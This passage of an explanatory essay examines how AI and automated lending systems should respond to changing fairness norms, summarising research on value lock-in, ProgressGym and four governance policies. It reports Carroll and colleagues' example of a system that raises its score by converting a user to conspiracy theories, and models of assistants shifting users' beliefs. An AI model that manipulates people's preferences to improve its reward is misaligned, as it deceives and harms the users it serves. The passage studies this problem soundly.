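With $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other default settings, the environment moves at half its original speed if the assistants have no influence, and at a third if they do. With an influence of 0.5, it moves at a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because both people and their institutions change more slowly.

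The users' lag shrinks in this case, from 40 to about 13 times the outside drift, because there is less movement to follow. Similarly, a fair decision system that slowed a change in the norm would reduce the variation, which would lower its bound on dynamic regret. By that measure, it would seem to follow the norm more closely, partly because it had held the norm back.

The model can also be used to quantify the objection that a frozen standard imposes its designers' values. In another extension, the developer's fixed values influence the assistant's model alongside the user's. If the two influences are equally strong, the assistant's model settles halfway between the user's values and the developer's. If two communities with no contact have best values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are 0, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings, so the developer's values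 halve the difference between them. If the environment keeps moving away from the developer's values, users' values follow at only half its speed, and the gap between users and the environment grows without limit.

### What the model assumes about right and wrong

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the environment defines which values are best, so any delay in following it counts as a loss. They acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, because the model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights. They also say that a strong attachment to past values might protect people in some catastrophes. If the environment moved towards stripping a minority of its rights, an assistant that kept its user 40 steps behind instead of 20 would be doing some good, but the model would still count the extra delay as a loss.

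The proposed remedy has the same weakness. The assistant would reduce its influence whenever the user's values were far from the environment, and speed up its learning. To do this, it would have to know which values were right, and nobody can give a bank that information.

The model concerns personal assistants and values in general. It contains no fairness constraint and no decisions about other people, so applying it to lending is an analogy. Its closest equivalent to a norm is the average of the users' values, and its environment partly represents changing conditions such as an ageing population. The assistants influence people through conversation, whereas a lender would have to do so another way, perhaps by getting applicants used to its rule or by explaining why the rule is fair. The model also leaves out generational turnover, so Tomašev and colleagues consider it reasonable only for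 periods shorter than a generation.

### An incentive to change people's minds

In that model, assistants influence people as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system may also come to influence people because doing so raises its score.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him is the best plan whenever the plan covers at least three steps. A bank that judged its fairness by the number of complaints would have a similar incentive, because the number would fall whether the bank treated applicants better or convinced them that they deserve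 no better.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences avoids that plan but can lock him into them. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he loses interest, it draws him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because once he is locked in, he will say he wants to stay as he is. A panel survey has the same weakness if the system has already influenced the panel.

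Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find faults in all of them. Four are close to policies that an operator might adopt for a changing norm:

| Whose judgment counts | Equivalent for a norm | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The person's original preferences | Keep the first norm | Lock-in |
| The preferences at each moment | Follow the current norm | Rewards changing people's minds |
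| The preferences the person would have had without the system | Follow the norm that would exist without the system | Gives up on any improvement the system could bring |
| All the preferences the person could have | Act only if every norm prefers this to doing nothing | Often allows nothing |

In the lending example, the last policy would block the move to demographic parity. The bank's original rule is fairer under equal opportunity and the 52% rule is fairer under demographic parity, so no switch between them is an improvement under both norms.

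Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics cannot show whether an influence is legitimate. The numbers in Bob's example could all stay the same while the story changed to make the influence seem desirable. For instance, a system might persuade someone to give up a prejudice, and he might resent the persuasion at first but later be glad of it. So an operator cannot dismiss a new norm merely because the operator's own system helped create it.

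### Evidence that AI systems change opinions

Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments showing that AI systems can change what people think. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model moved towards its views on a policy issue. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. In the third, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this last change, which is the reverse of Bob's example. But none of the experiments examined accepted definitions of fairness or tested what happens when the system then learns from the people it has persuaded.

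Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled that feedback mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, with 100 people and one AI system trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The system learns from the people, who take its answer as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. If each side weights the other's reported certainty at more than a tenth of its face value, the group becomes ever more confident of a wrong answer. A norm is not a measurable quantity, but an operator could set off a similar loop by surveying its customers, announcing the result as an expert finding, and surveying them again.

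Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to decline at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their beliefs. The study lends some support to the idea of a loop, but it does not show that a system has changed a norm of fairness.

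### Four policies

An operator could keep its standard fixed, follow the accepted norm automatically, follow the norm unless it falls below a fixed floor of rights, or change its standard only when an accountable body approves. To compare these policies, suppose that 80 single parents who would repay a loan apply for one each month. Under today's norm, the bank may refuse a quarter of them to save on checks, so 60 get loans. In one future, people come to think that all 80 should get loans. In the other, people come to think that the bank may refuse every single parent, and the bank does so if its policy allows it. The floor guarantees loans to half of the 80, and the accountable body takes a year to decide.

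| Policy | Loans a month if the norm improves | Loans a month if the norm worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | 60 | 60 |
| Automatic tracking | 80 | 0 |
| Tracking above a floor | 80 | 40 |
| Approval by a body | 60 for a year, then 80 if it agrees | 60 for a year, then 0 if it agrees |

Developers set **a fixed standard** when they learn people's preferences once and then optimise for them, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a common approach. It is appealing because a system that ignores changes of mind seems to have no incentive to cause them, but Carroll and colleagues show that some incentive can remain, since satisfying someone's original wishes may itself change the person. In one example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

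**Automatic tracking** is closest to what Tzeng and Dignum, and Tomašev and colleagues, recommend, since both groups want systems that adapt as values evolve. With the numbers in the table, tracking gains 20 loans a month over a fixed standard if the norm improves and loses 60 if it worsens, so it is the better policy only if improvement is more than three times as likely as deterioration. With the floor, the gain and the loss are both 20, so tracking is better if improvement is more likely than deterioration.

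Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, object that merely following people's values tends to reinforce the status quo. They want AI systems to anticipate moral progress. To test this, they trained language models on writing from each century from the 13th to the 21st, as stand-ins for the people of the time. They compared methods that learn the current century's values with methods that extend past trends. Neither approach was consistently better, and straight-line forecasts did worse than learning current values in most comparisons. Qiu and colleagues stress that the results are exploratory. The texts are almost all in English, and the models reflect historical trends only to a limited degree.

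This benchmark concerns changing values, so it is closer to norm change than to data drift, but it does not test fairness rules. It also does not assume which direction progress takes. It scores systems on how close they come to the values of later centuries, so a system that correctly anticipated a return to persecution would score well. Van de Poel separates explaining why values changed from judging whether the change was progress or regress.

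**A floor of rights** fits Taebi's view that good governance has to consider both whether people accept a technology and whether it is ethically acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues mention a similar design, in which a system's written principles set outer limits and leave it free within them. Neither work applies the idea specifically to fairness norms. Deciding what goes into the floor is difficult because it protects only the groups and interests its authors thought of. A floor written before anyone considered single parents would not have protected them in the second future. Its authors can also be mistaken, so there has to be some way to change the floor, preferably one that is harder than changing an ordinary norm.

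**Approval by an accountable body** has a precedent in the transplant network, whose board voted on the new kidney formula and on the correction of waiting times. Tomašev and colleagues point to Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public deliberation to write the principles for an AI model. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But approval takes time. In the example, a year's delay means 240 fewer loans for single parents if the norm improves and 720 more if it worsens. Approval also doesn't guarantee a good or popular decision. The CFPB followed a formal procedure when it changed the US lending rule, and the two sides would still disagree about which column of the table that change belongs in.

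An operator can combine the last two policies by having a body approve each change and forbidding any change that goes below the floor. This would give single parents 80 loans a month after a year in the first future and at least 40 in the second. The combination is probably safest for decisions as serious as those about loans and organs, where a harmful change to the norm can do more damage than a late improvement. For advertising, where the stakes are usually lower, quicker tracking may be reasonable.

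Good design can also reduce how often the question comes up. *Design for value change* (2018) proposes technical features for coping with changes in values, and Van Der Weij and colleagues explain three of them. Designers can build a system that they can alter later, one that people can use in different ways, or one that does reasonably well under several sets of values. The bank's compromise rule is an example of the third kind. It satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but it leads to more wrong decisions.

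### Separating the system's influence from the norm

None of the four policies stops a system from influencing the norm. An accountable body that relies on surveys could approve a change that the operator had persuaded people to accept. A bank could measure its own influence on acceptance by explaining its rule to a random half of its applicants and then asking all of them whether the rule is fair. Suppose 200 of the 500 applicants who got no explanation object, compared with 150 of the 500 who got one. The difference of 10 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so the explanation almost certainly changed some people's minds.

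The experiment would miss slower influence, such as people getting used to the rule, and it would understate the effect if applicants discussed the explanation with one another. The body would also have to decide which figure to use. The 40% objection rate among applicants who weren't given the explanation is the better guide to the norm if the explanation was misleading, while the 30% rate among those who were given it is better if it told them something true and relevant that they hadn't known.
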